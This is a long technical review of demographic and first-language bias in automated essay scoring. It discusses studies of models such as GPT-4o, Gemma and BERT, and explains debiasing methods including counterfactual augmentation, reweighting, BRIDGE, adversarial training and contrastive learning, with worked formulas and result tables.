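Plasencia-Calaña compared the smaller GPT-4o-mini with a trained scorer that used hand-made features, measuring equalized odds separately at each score level. For a score of 4, for example, this measures how much more often the system gives a 4 to boys than to girls, both among students who deserve a 4 and among those who don't. On eight of the nine topics with published figures, the gender gaps averaged 0.06 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.05 for the trained scorer, so neither is clearly fairer by gender. The trained scorer's gaps by economic disadvantage reached 0.23 on those topics.

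On the remaining topic, seeking multiple opinions, the trained scorer's gaps were as high as 0.62 for gender and 0.91 for race. These figures deserve little weight because the test set was so small. Plasencia-Calaña used the dataset's own split into training and test essays, as did Kwako and Ormerod, who had only seven test essays on this topic. With seven essays, a single student can change a rate by a seventh or more. The same doubt applies to the QWK of 0.81 for predicting scores on this topic from the writers' traits alone. The next highest QWK, 0.57 for an essay question about distance learning, is more reliable because Kwako and Ormerod had 656 test essays on it.

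### First language

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 on 480 TOEFL essays and tested it on 12,100 others, 1,100 for each of 11 first languages. The public data include only the band (low, medium or high) that ETS raters gave each essay, not the exact human scores.

Among essays that human raters had placed in the same band, Gemma gave higher scores to those by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to those by speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. On a scale from 0 to 5, the gap was 0.21 points for low essays, 0.33 for medium ones and 0.30 for high ones. Gemma moved 52 percent of the European group's low essays into a higher band, but only 34 percent of the East Asian group's. Of the essays that human raters had placed in the high band, Gemma also placed 86 percent of the German speakers' essays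 there, but only 52 percent of the Japanese speakers'.

A shortage of training examples can't explain why Gemma scored some language groups lower than others. Chinese speakers wrote more of the 480 training essays than any other group, yet Gemma scored them below average for their band. Korean and Spanish speakers contributed almost equal numbers, 56 and 52, but Gemma scored the Korean speakers low and the Spanish speakers high.

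The width of the bands may explain part of the 0.33-point gap. The medium band covers human scores from 2.5 to 3.5, and a stronger group's medium essays will tend to lie nearer the top. If scores in each group follow a bell curve, the share of essays in each band implies a real difference of roughly 0.1 points within the medium band. Random rater error would add to that. Some of the 0.33 points probably remains, which makes this the best evidence of a sizeable gap beyond the human ratings. Settling the matter would require the exact human scores.

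### Can the model tell who wrote the essay?

A scorer can treat groups differently without detecting group membership, by rewarding length or penalising certain phrases. But several debiasing methods remove information about group membership, so it helps to know how much of that information a scorer encodes.

Kwako and Ormerod froze their trained XLNet and fitted a new output layer to predict each student's traits from the embedding used for scoring. They measured success with kappa, which is interpreted like QWK, and nearly all the values were below 0.4. The exception was English-learner status on the distance-learning topic, at 0.75. These numbers may overstate how much information about identity the embedding contained, because English learners score lower on average, so an embedding that contained only the score would still predict their status to some extent. The test also doesn't show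 whether XLNet used the information when scoring.

Researchers can ask a chatbot to guess a writer's demographics from an essay. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, gave GPT-4o 5,592 PERSUADE essays on six topics. In separate sessions, they asked it to guess the writer's gender, guess whether the writer was a native speaker, and score the essay. It guessed gender for only 4 to 13 percent of the essays on each topic, and about 92 percent of those guesses were right.

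GPT-4o guessed the language background of almost every writer and was right 82 percent of the time. Always answering "native" would have done better, with an accuracy of 92 percent averaged over the topics. GPT-4o beat that rule only on distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native speakers, compared with 3 to 7 percent on the other topics.

When GPT-4o correctly guessed a writer's language background, its scoring errors were 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones. In these cases, language background explained 9.3 percent of the variation in its errors after accounting for the human score. When it guessed wrongly or declined to guess, it showed no significant bias on any of the three measures. This could mean that GPT-4o treats writers differently once it recognises their background. But the non-native writers it recognised probably also had the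 most unusual English, which may be harder for anyone to score. Yang and colleagues don't report whether these writers' scores were too high or too low.

### The same content in another style

A counterfactual test can change the style of an answer instead of a name. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer three ways, keeping the content the same: one with grammar errors, one with slang and one with non-native phrasing. Two chatbots, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, were told to ignore style and graded all the versions from 1 to 10.

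| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama 3.3 | Points lost, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Slang and informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

In mathematics and programming the changes made little difference. The largest significant loss was 0.40 points, for non-native phrasing in Qwen's mathematics grades.

The essay penalties are far larger than anything in the audits of trained scorers, but they are weaker evidence of bias than their size suggests. The wording of an essay is part of how well it makes its case, whereas a phrase like "2x is becoming 8" doesn't change the algebra. The researchers assigned one human score to each question rather than to each version, so nobody knows how much a human grader would have deducted for the same changes. The results also come from only 20 essay questions.

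*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of language models in education, describes an experiment by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored identical writing samples. The scores changed when the description of the student gave a different race, social class or type of school. Because the writing was the same, the gap came from the chatbot. A school can avoid this form of bias by leaving the description out.

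### Exams in use, and medicine

The audits above tested models that researchers had built or rented. There is less evidence about the systems that score real exams, such as ETS's e-rater for essays and SpeechRater for speech. According to *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024), testing programmes typically run or report only one group comparison, the standardized mean difference between human and machine scores. This comparison does not detect bias that the machine copied from the human raters.

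Medicine is a useful comparison because researchers can often check a diagnosis against something firmer than another person's opinion of the text. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) compared the accuracy of three chatbots across patients' race and sex. In text-only tests, GPT-5 showed no significant racial differences. With one prompting method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 9 percent lower odds of a correct diagnosis for Hispanic men than for White men. With another, Gemini 2.5 Flash had 13 percent lower odds for Asian men than for Black men. The text-only tests produced four significant differences among 108 racial comparisons, and chance alone would produce about five.

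Equal accuracy in diagnosis doesn't guarantee equal treatment afterwards. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (2025) reviews 11 studies of racial and ethnic bias, which had mixed results. GPT-4 was equally accurate across racial groups in one study, but in another it recommended advanced imaging less often for patients from underrepresented groups.

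## Does changing the training data remove the bias?

Changing the training data works well against bias that particular words trigger, such as "he" and "she". It has helped much less with bias against groups whose members write differently. In published tests on scoring models, adding or reweighting examples from such groups brought mostly small gains, and sometimes none. These methods also don't change the human ratings, so a model trained on more essays by English learners will learn any prejudice in those essays' scores more exactly.

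### Swapping the words that mark a group

Counterfactual data augmentation adds a second version of each training text in which the group terms have changed places. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, set it out for gender:

1. Write a list of word pairs, such as he/she, actor/actress and king/queen.
2. Copy each training text and replace every listed word with its partner. In an example from *It's All in the Name* (2019), "the woman cleaned the kitchen" becomes "the man cleaned the kitchen".
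3. Give the copy the same label as the original.
4. Train the model on the originals and the copies together.

If D is the original set of texts x with labels y, and c is the swap, the new training set is

D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) ∈ D}

Suppose managers gave 100 job applications mentioning a women's team an average score of 3.0, and 100 mentioning a men's team an average of 3.6. If we add a copy of each application with the phrase swapped and the score unchanged, each phrase appears in 200 applications that average 3.3. The phrase no longer helps predict the score, so training no longer rewards the model for using it. This works even though the managers' ratings were biased. But if the applications that originally mentioned a women's team also mention softball more often, and softball isn't on the list of terms to swap, the model can still use softball to predict the score.

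Blindly swapping every listed word produces errors. "Her teacher was proud of her" should become "his teacher was proud of him", so the program must identify the grammatical role of each "her". Lu and colleagues also leave a word alone when it refers to a named person, since Queen Elizabeth would otherwise become a king. Other errors are harder to catch with rules. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example of a swapped sentence where a man has hot flashes because of menopause.

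The method did well on pronoun resolution. Lu and colleagues measured how much more strongly a model linked an occupation to "he" than to "she" in sentences such as "The doctor ran because he is late". Augmentation cut this difference by 66 percent, and accuracy rose slightly, from 67.2 to 67.4. Editing the word embeddings instead cut the difference by 32 percent. The test suited augmentation because it measured the effect of the same kind of words that the training had swapped.

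The method assumes that the two versions differ only in the group they indicate, and that the label is right for both. In an essay, the first assumption usually fails. If a student writes "my coach said she was proud of me", swapping the pronoun changes the coach's gender but not the writer's. In *Balancing out Bias*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) found that gender-swapping could not be applied directly to their tasks, which concern the traits of the people behind the texts.

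An English learner's background shows mostly in grammar and phrasing. According to *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026), mistakes with determiners ("a", "the"), prepositions, verbs and spelling make up 37 to 43 percent of the corrections in three collections of learners' English. No list of word pairs covers these mistakes. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared English learners' science answers with other students' answers that had received the same score. Given one answer from each group, a simple classifier using BERT embeddings could tell them apart 79 to 83 percent of the time. Some of that accuracy may reflect content, since the scale had only three levels and answers at the same level can differ in quality. Still, swapping "he" and "she" in those answers would have left almost all of the clues in place.

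### The damage to fluency, and a repair

Developers also use swapped text to retrain a general language model before fine-tuning it for a task. This retraining can make the model worse at language. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, attribute the damage to a mismatch between the swapped sentences and the natural text used in pretraining. Their method, Context-CDA, adds two steps after the swap. First, a larger model, Llama 3 8B, rewrites each swapped sentence with more context. Context-CDA then estimates how uncertain the smaller model is about the meaning of each rewritten sentence and discards the 30 percent with the highest uncertainty.

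The table shows how often two models chose a meaningful sentence over a meaningless one, and how often they chose a gender stereotype over its opposite. An unbiased model would choose the stereotype 50 percent of the time.

| Training | BERT: meaningful | BERT: stereotype | GPT-2: meaningful | GPT-2: stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 79.9% | 60.0% | 77.5% | 63.2% |
| Word swapping | 68.4% | 58.6% | 69.6% | 57.3% |
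| Context-CDA | 78.7% | 57.8% | 75.3% | 56.1% |

Context-CDA recovered most of the lost fluency. It removed less of the bias, particularly in BERT, where about four fifths of the original preference for stereotypes remained. When Parihar and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT for particular tasks, Context-CDA often only matched plain swapping in both bias and accuracy. So a drop in fluency doesn't necessarily mean an equally large drop in a fine-tuned model's accuracy. The researchers tested only male and female terms.

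Context-CDA would be hard to use on rated essays because adding context changes the essay, which may then deserve a different score. A developer could apply Context-CDA to BERT before fine-tuning it as a scorer, but the model would then learn whatever patterns the ratings contain during fine-tuning.

### Giving a small group more weight

Reweighting leaves the texts alone and changes how much each one counts during training. Han and colleagues give a text with label y from group g the weight

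w(y, g) = n(y) / (G × n(y, g))

where n(y) is the number of texts with that label, n(y, g) is the number of those that come from group g, and G is the number of groups. Suppose that 200 training essays received the top score, 190 from native speakers and 10 from English learners. Each native speaker's essay gets a weight of 200 / (2 × 190) = 0.53, and each English learner's essay gets 200 / (2 × 10) = 10. Both groups now have the same total influence on what the model learns about top essays.

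The effect of balancing training data depends on which quantities the developer balances. Han and colleagues trained models to identify which of 28 professions a short biography described, and compared how often the models correctly classified women and men in each profession.

| What the weights equalize | Accuracy | Gap between women and men (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| The two genders overall | 82.3% | 15.6 |
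| The two genders within each profession | 79.4% | 9.7 |
| Every combination of gender and profession | 74.7% | 7.4 |

Giving men and women equal total weight in the training data barely reduced the bias, because it left the link between gender and profession in place. If most nurses in the data are women, they are still the majority of nurses after every man's biography gets the same extra weight. A scoring model has the same problem if English learners' essays get more weight but most of them still have low scores.

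Reweighting assumes that the few examples available represent the group well and are rated soundly. With a weight of 10, one careless rating does ten times the usual harm. The weights may also lose their effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influence a neural network early in training but matter less and less if the network can classify all its training examples correctly. Intuitively, once the error on an essay is close to zero, ten times that error is also close to zero. Some common training settings restore part of the effect. Fan and Yun (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, gave English learners' essays about 6.5 times the weight and narrowed the scoring gap among strong essays by only 8.7 percent.

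A developer can also balance the groups by leaving out texts from the larger one. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, using 21 questions from the California Science Test. Raters score the short written answers to these questions 0, 1 or 2. For each question, the researchers trained BERT on four sets of equal size. The table gives median results for the questions with only about 200 answers by English learners.

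| Training answers | Accuracy | English learners' average score below other students' |
|---|---|---|
| (Human ratings) | – | 0.49 |
| Both groups, natural proportions | 76% | 0.47 |
| Both groups, equal numbers | 76% | 0.37 |
| Other students only | 74% | 0.43 |
| English learners only | 54% | 0.14 |

Training on equal numbers of English learners and other students made the score gap between them significantly smaller than the gap in human scores. Guo and colleagues can't say whether this means less bias or just lower scores for the other students, so they recommend keeping the natural proportions until there is more evidence. A small gap can be misleading. The model trained only on English learners (last row) had by far the smallest gap, but it got nearly half the scores wrong.

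With about 30,000 answers by English learners, all four models came within 0.02 points of the gap in human scores, so the mix of training data hardly mattered. With about 1,000, the researchers again found no significant distortion, but their test couldn't have found any with only five questions of that size. The smallest p-value it can give for five pairs is 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

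*AI Gender Bias, Disparities, and Fairness* (2023) found that scorers trained on both boys' and girls' answers gave fairer results than scorers trained on answers from one gender. Both groups need to be in the training data, but the evidence for forcing equal numbers is weak.

### Copying and inventing examples

Oversampling repeats texts from the small group. Ten copies of an essay have roughly the same effect as one copy with a weight of 10, and the same drawbacks. Djagba, Haudek and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Data Augmentation and Resampling Strategies for Transformer-Based Models*, warn that a model may memorize the repeated texts and learn nothing that applies to new ones. Only 19 of their 1,466 physics answers combined energy and electrical force in a full explanation. Using each of the 19 about 76 times would balance the numbers but add no new ways of phrasing the idea.

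SMOTE, a widely used alternative, creates new examples between existing ones. It takes the list of numbers that represents one text, a, and that of a similar text from the same class, b, and computes

new example = a + r × (b − a)

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If a is (2, 6), b is (4, 10) and r is 0.5, the new example is (3, 8). SMOTE assumes that a point between two top answers also represents a top answer. No actual text corresponds to that point, so no rater can check.

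Language models can write synthetic essays, which a rater could check, but these tend to be too correct. Nguyen (2026), in *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring*, fine-tuned a generator on learners' essays with every error marked, so that it would make similar mistakes. Its essays still generally had fewer errors per 100 words than real ones at the same level. Scorers trained on them beat scorers trained on ordinary synthetic essays in 11 of 12 comparisons with larger training sets, but the results were mixed with 50 or 100 essays. That is discouraging for debiasing, because there are often very few essays from the group in question. Synthetic essays with too few errors could even do harm, by teaching a scorer that essays scored 3 have fewer errors than real ones do.

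### How a shortage of examples can widen a gap

Wang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Guo's study, designed a method called BRIDGE for English learners who write excellent answers, the group with the fewest examples. On the California Science Test, a median of 3.76 percent of English learners' answers received the top score of 2. These top-scoring answers make up less than 1 percent of all answers, so a model that minimizes its average error learns what a top answer looks like almost entirely from other students' work.

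The researchers call the result bias amplification: the gap between groups in the model's scores is larger than the gap in the human ratings. They derive it from two kinds of error. For each group, FP is the share of all its answers that the model raises to a 2 when the rater gave less. FN is the share that the model denies a 2 when the rater gave one. The model's rate of top scores is therefore the human rate plus FP minus FN. Subtracting the human gap from the model's gap leaves only the errors:

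amplification = (FP_others − FP_learners) + (FN_learners − FN_others)

Suppose that each group has 1,000 answers:

| | Other students | English learners |
|---|---|---|
| Top scores from raters | 250 | 40 |
| Wrongly raised to a 2 | 30 | 5 |
| Wrongly denied a 2 | 25 | 15 |
| Top scores from the model | 255 | 30 |

The human gap is 21.0 percentage points and the model's is 22.5, so the amplification is 1.5 points. The formula gives the same result: (30 − 5) + (15 − 25) = 15 per 1,000. The English learners have fewer wrongly denied answers than the other students, but these make up a larger share of their top answers: 15 of 40, compared with 25 of 250.

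A model with the same error rates in both groups would narrow the gap in top scores between them. If it recognised 90 percent of real top answers and wrongly gave top scores to 3 percent of the rest, its gap would be 0.87 times the human gap. A wider gap therefore means that the error rates differ between groups. One possible cause is unfamiliar phrasing. Another is random error in the human ratings, which shrinks the human gap, so that even a perfect scorer would seem to amplify it.

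### What BRIDGE does

BRIDGE builds the missing examples from two things that are plentiful: top answers by other students, and ordinary answers by English learners.

1. GPT-4o receives a top answer by another student and rewrites its scientific content in the style of a real English learner's answer.
2. A second model, trained to tell real answers from synthetic ones, estimates the probability that the result is real. The program keeps it only if this exceeds 0.6.
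3. The answer joins the training data as a top-scoring answer by an English learner.
4. The developer fine-tunes BERT on the real and synthetic answers together.

The filter checks whether an answer looks real. It doesn't check whether the answer still deserves a 2 after the rewriting.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on five questions with roughly 200,000 answers each, 30,000 of them by English learners. To imitate a small test, they trained on 1 percent of the available training data, or about 1,400 answers per question. By their figures, that would include only about 5 to 26 top answers by English learners. They compared BRIDGE with three other ways of adding 20 more such answers: real ones from held-back data, copies of existing ones, and paraphrases by GPT-4o. They repeated everything with ten random seeds, which change the chance elements of training. The table shows the average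 amplification in percentage points.

| Question | Nothing added | Real answers | Copies | Paraphrases | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 1.07 | 0.82 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 1.21 | 1.32 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.31 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 0.50 |

When nothing was added to the training data, the gap in the model's scores was 3.4 to 9.0 percent larger than the gap in human scores on all five questions. Guo's study found no significant widening when the training data kept its natural proportions, but effects this small would be hard to detect by comparing a handful of questions.

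BRIDGE reduced the amplification on four questions, and on average did slightly better than real answers by English learners. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The reduction in amplification was statistically significant on questions 1 and 5 but inconclusive on question 3. On question 4 nothing reduced the amplification, including the real answers. Copies raised it by 28 percent and paraphrases by 43 percent, although these increases are no larger than the variation between seeds.

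The filter helped most when GPT-4o wrote poor examples. On question 3, where spot checks found fewer good ones, rewriting alone reduced amplification only from 0.73 to 0.71, and adding the filter reduced it to 0.31. On question 5, rewriting alone produced nearly all of the reduction.

The effects are small in absolute terms. Wang and colleagues report that BRIDGE removed 93 percent of the extra gap in average scores on question 5, but that extra gap was only 0.013 points on a scale from 0 to 2. Amplification fell by an average of about half a percentage point across the five questions. That is very little for English learners as a whole, though it matters more to the roughly 4 in 100 who earn a top score.

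It's also unclear which English learners benefited. Amplification falls when the model recognises more of their top answers, but also when it wrongly raises the scores of more of their weak ones. In the example above, 15 extra undeserved 2s for English learners would bring amplification to zero. The published table gives only the total, so BRIDGE may have reduced amplification partly by teaching the model to reward learner-like phrasing. Separate error rates for English learners would show whether it did.

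### Oversampling successful applicants

Hiring models are often trained on a company's past decisions, and a developer can change each group's success rate in that data. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues, 2023) did this with data on 2,501 applicants to an American service company. The company had advanced 60 percent of White applicants, 46 percent of Black applicants and 37 percent of Hispanic applicants to the next stage. The Black and Hispanic rates were 0.77 and 0.62 times the White rate, and American guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination.

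The researchers added copies of successful Black and Hispanic applicants, or synthetic ones made with SMOTE, to the training data until the ratio of each group's success rate to the White rate reached a chosen value. They trained 9,702 models on different combinations of interview transcripts, questionnaire answers and algorithms. The table shows results for the most accurate type of model when half of all new applicants passed.

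| Training data | Accuracy | Black/White ratio | Hispanic/White ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 70.6% | 0.715 | 0.611 |
| Equal success rates | 69.3% | 0.747 | 0.649 |

Eliminating the gap in the training data only slightly reduced the gap in the model's decisions. The Black/White ratio was still lower than in the company's own decisions. Even when the researchers made Black and Hispanic applicants 1.4 times as successful as White ones in the training data, the ratio for all non-White applicants rose only from 0.69 to 0.79, and accuracy fell by 2.7 points. Copied and synthetic applicants worked about equally well, and also equalizing group sizes raised the ratios by only about 0.01.

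The likely reason is that the extra copies don't change what new applicants say. The model still bases its decisions on their interview and questionnaire answers, so if those answers differ between groups, its decisions will too. Models that used only interviews had a much better average Black/White ratio on the original data, 0.87, but they were right only 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 50.6 percent for rejecting everyone. Low accuracy doesn't by itself produce equal treatment, though. Models that used only the questionnaire were right even less often, 56.8 percent of the time, and their average Black/White ratio was just 0.69.

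"Accuracy" here means agreement with the company's past decisions. Hickman and colleagues had no data on how well people did the job, so they could not tell whether the lost accuracy meant worse hires. They also note that a model that copied past decisions perfectly could not reduce the gap. In *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, the journal article that includes this study, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) expect machine learning to bring incremental improvements but not to solve the problem.

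### When language is what the test measures

BRIDGE depends on separating what a student says from how the student says it. This is reasonable on a science test, because a correct explanation of why two charged objects repel each other is still correct even if it is missing an "a" or "the". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the separation may fail where language is part of what the test measures, and they haven't tested the method on long essays.

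ELLIPSE, one of the collections Nguyen used, contains about 6,500 essays by English learners. Its raters judged overall language proficiency as well as grammar, vocabulary, syntax and other aspects of writing. If GPT-4o rewrote one of the best essays with a weaker writer's grammar, the original score would no longer be right. Keeping that score would train the model to overlook errors the test is meant to measure, but developers would need new human ratings to know how much to lower it.

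## Can a model be trained not to use group membership?

Training has so far reduced scoring models' reliance on group membership in experiments, but hasn't eliminated it. Developers add a second goal to the training objective, such as producing an embedding that doesn't reveal whether the writer is an English learner. The most promising result in essay scoring comes from a 2026 experiment that narrowed the gap between English learners and other writers by 40 percent among strong essays and also raised accuracy. But the experiment has a serious flaw because most of the English learners' essays came from a separate collection, with different essay questions and a different scoring standard.

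### Training against a critic

Adversarial training adds a second network, the critic, which predicts the protected attribute from the embedding that the scorer uses. Let h(x) be the embedding of essay x, y its human rating and z the writer's group. Training adjusts the critic to minimize

L_critic = L(critic(h(x)), z)

and adjusts the rest of the model to minimize

L_task − λ × L_critic, where L_task = L(scorer(h(x)), y)

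Here L measures the error of a prediction, and λ sets the weight on the critic's error. The minus sign makes the model's loss fall when the critic's error rises.

A technique called gradient reversal handles both goals in one pass. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the error changes when that weight changes slightly, and it determines which way training moves the weight.

1. The model turns an essay into an embedding. The output layer predicts the score from it, and the critic predicts the writer's group.
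2. The program computes both errors and works backwards through the network to find the gradients.
3. The critic's own weights move in the direction that makes the critic more accurate.
4. Between the critic and the embedding, a gradient reversal layer multiplies the critic's gradients by −λ. The layers that produce the embedding therefore move in a direction that makes the critic less accurate, balanced against the need to reduce the scoring error.

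Choosing λ is difficult. Suppose the critic gives the correct group a probability of 0.9. Its error, by the usual measure for classifiers, is −ln 0.9 = 0.11. If the embedding reveals nothing about the group and the two groups are equally common, the critic can do no better than 0.5, for an error of 0.69. With λ = 0.1, hiding the group lowers the model's loss by about 0.06, nine times the squared scoring error of 0.0064 in the DualBERT example. So a weight that looks small can make hiding the group matter more to the loss than scoring accurately. With a much smaller weight, the critic may have no effect.

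"Adversarial training" can also mean training a model on deliberately altered inputs. *Phrase-Level Adversarial Training for Mitigating Bias in Neural Network-based Automatic Essay Scoring* (2024) does this with essays to make scorers more robust, without using a critic or a protected attribute.

### What a fresh classifier could still find

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether a critic's failure means that the information about group membership is gone. They were interested in hiring, credit and insurance but knew of no suitable public data, so they used tweets. Their models predicted either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. Half of the tweets came from each group, so random guessing would identify the author's group 50 percent of the time. The race labels were rough because an earlier project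 had inferred them from location and wording.

After adversarial training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the embeddings and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the critic, to predict the attribute.

| Task and attribute | New classifier's accuracy, no critic in training | New classifier's accuracy, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
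| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

On the sentiment task, the critic was right 49.0 percent of the time, no better than chance. The new classifier was still right on 56.0 percent of the same tweets, and on 59.7 percent of tweets not used in the adversarial training.

Stronger critics helped only somewhat. Using five critics at once lowered the sentiment figure for race to 54.8 percent, but sentiment accuracy fell to 63.8 percent. With ten critics, or with λ = 5, the model could no longer learn the sentiment task. No setting worked best for every attribute, and none removed the leakage completely.

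A likely reason is that the embedding keeps changing while the critic learns. Training removes whatever clue the critic is using at that moment but leaves others, which a new classifier can find once the embedding has stopped changing. Elazar and Goldberg also found that the tweets the new classifier classified most consistently contained rarer words, which give training few examples from which to remove their association with a group. This suggests that the method may work less well for English learners, whose writing contains many unusual phrasings that each occur only a few times.

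These networks were small and predate BERT, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. A developer who uses adversarial training should still run the same check, testing the finished embeddings with a newly trained classifier instead of relying on the critic's accuracy.

### A critic that knows the rating

Hiding group membership completely would be the wrong goal for most tests. English learners get lower human ratings on average than other students, so a rating gives some information about the writer's group. If an embedding contained no information about the group, the scores computed from it would have the same distribution in both groups (demographic parity), which would be wrong wherever the groups really differ in the skill being tested. A critic that is given only the embedding therefore works against accurate scoring.

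*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) addresses this by giving the critic both the model's output and the correct answer, which in essay scoring would be the human rating. The critic already has the group information in the rating, so training penalizes the model only for group information that its score adds. The method aims at equalized odds and also works for continuous scores.

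Their training step differs from gradient reversal too. If g is the gradient of the task loss and h the gradient of the critic's loss, the program moves the weights against

g − proj_h(g) − α × h

The middle term removes the part of the ordinary update that would change the critic's error. The last term, weighted by α, increases that error.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on American census data, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 without treating women and men differently. Accuracy fell from 86.0 to 84.5 percent.

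| Error | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners classed as high | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| High earners classed as low | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The error rates became nearly equal, but high-earning women hardly benefited. The gap among high earners narrowed almost entirely because the model misclassified more men. If a bank used such a model to approve loans for high earners, it would turn away eligible women about as often as before.

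Zhang and colleagues call adversarial training "hard to get right and often touchy". Their models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds until the researchers increased α gradually during training.

### Penalizing the gap directly

A fairness penalty needs no critic. The developer adds the unwanted difference itself to the loss, for example

L = L_task + λ × (e_native − e_learner)²

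where e is a group's average error, model score minus human rating, among essays with the same rating. Suppose that native speakers' essays rated 5 have an average error of −0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and English learners' essays rated 5 have an average error of −0.12. The difference is 0.10, which adds 0.01 × λ to the loss. Researchers have trained hiring models with penalties on group differences.

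Such a penalty avoids the instability of two competing networks, but it applies only to the difference its formula measures. With this formula, a model could avoid the penalty by overrating some English learners and underrating others by the same amount.

The penalty also needs enough essays to compare. Training usually processes a small batch at a time, and Fan and Yun used batches of 16 essays. About 12 percent of their test essays were rated above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the training data were similar, a typical batch contained about two essays this strong, often from the same group. A penalty on the gap between groups among strong essays then could not be calculated in many batches.

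### Rewarding unbiased answers

Developers can also debias a chatbot with preference training or reinforcement learning. In preference training, they collect a biased and an unbiased answer to the same question and train the chatbot to make the unbiased one more likely. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes several answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.

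Deng and Ji (2025), in *Multi-Reward GRPO Fine-Tuning for De-biasing Large Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to reduce prejudices found in China, such as those against people from particular regions or occupations. Meta's Llama 3.1 wrote four answers to each question. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. If the rewards are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is 0.7, so training makes the first answer more likely and the last two less likely. The reward was

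R = (w_fair × R_fair + w_form × R_form) / (w_fair + w_form)

R_fair is the probability, according to a separate classifier, that the answer is neutral. R_form combines relevance, fluency and length with penalties for repetition and for copying the question. Deng and Ji gave fairness a third of the total weight early in training and 64 percent at the end.

The fairness score rose from 0.74 to 0.93 and relevance from 0.81 to 0.84, while fluency fell from 0.88 to 0.87. The fairness gain is hard to interpret because Deng and Ji describe no measure of fairness other than the classifier that supplied the reward. A chatbot can learn wording that this classifier rates as neutral without becoming fairer in other ways.

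The experiment also dealt with how a chatbot talks about people, not how it scores their work. A chatbot that no longer insults people from a region might still give their essays lower scores. To debias scoring, a developer could reward the model for agreeing with human ratings and penalize it whenever its score changes with the writer's name. But qualities left out of the reward can get worse, as the written comments did in the experiment by Jin and colleagues.

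### Aligning essays with the same rating

Contrastive training pulls together the embeddings of paired texts that should count as equivalent and pushes other embeddings apart. *FairFil* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2021) applied this to pairs such as "He is good at playing his basketball" and the same sentence with "she" and "her". It left the language model unchanged and trained a small network on top of it to give both versions similar embeddings. A weighted penalty in the loss also discouraged embeddings that revealed the gendered word. The method assumes that all the bias comes from listed words, so, like word swapping, it can't produce a native speaker's version of an English learner's essay.

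Fan and Yun's method, Contrastive Learning with Matched Essay Pairs (CL-MEP), uses essays by different people that received the same rating. The data were 24,278 essays from ASAP 2.0, about 3,276 of them by English learners, and about 6,500 essays from ELLIPSE, all by English learners. Fan and Yun rescaled all ratings to run from 0 to 1 and kept 20 percent of the essays for testing.

1. They fine-tune DeBERTa-v3, a Microsoft model related to BERT, to predict the ratings. This is the baseline scorer.
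2. For each native speaker's essay, the anchor A, they find an English learner's essay P with a rating within 0.02 of the anchor's. They add an essay N from either group whose rating differs by more than 0.20.
3. They do the same with English learners' essays as anchors and native speakers' essays as matches. Both directions together give about 34,000 triplets.
4. They remove the output layer and train the model on the triplets.
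5. They attach a new output layer and train it to predict ratings, while freezing most of the model to preserve the new embeddings.

The triplet loss is

L = max(0, d(A, P) − d(A, N) + 1)

where d is the distance between two embeddings. If P is 3.0 away from the anchor and N is 3.4 away, the loss is 0.6. Training then moves the embeddings until N is at least 1 farther from the anchor than P is, at which point the loss is zero. An embedding organized by language background would have a high loss, because P always comes from the other group.

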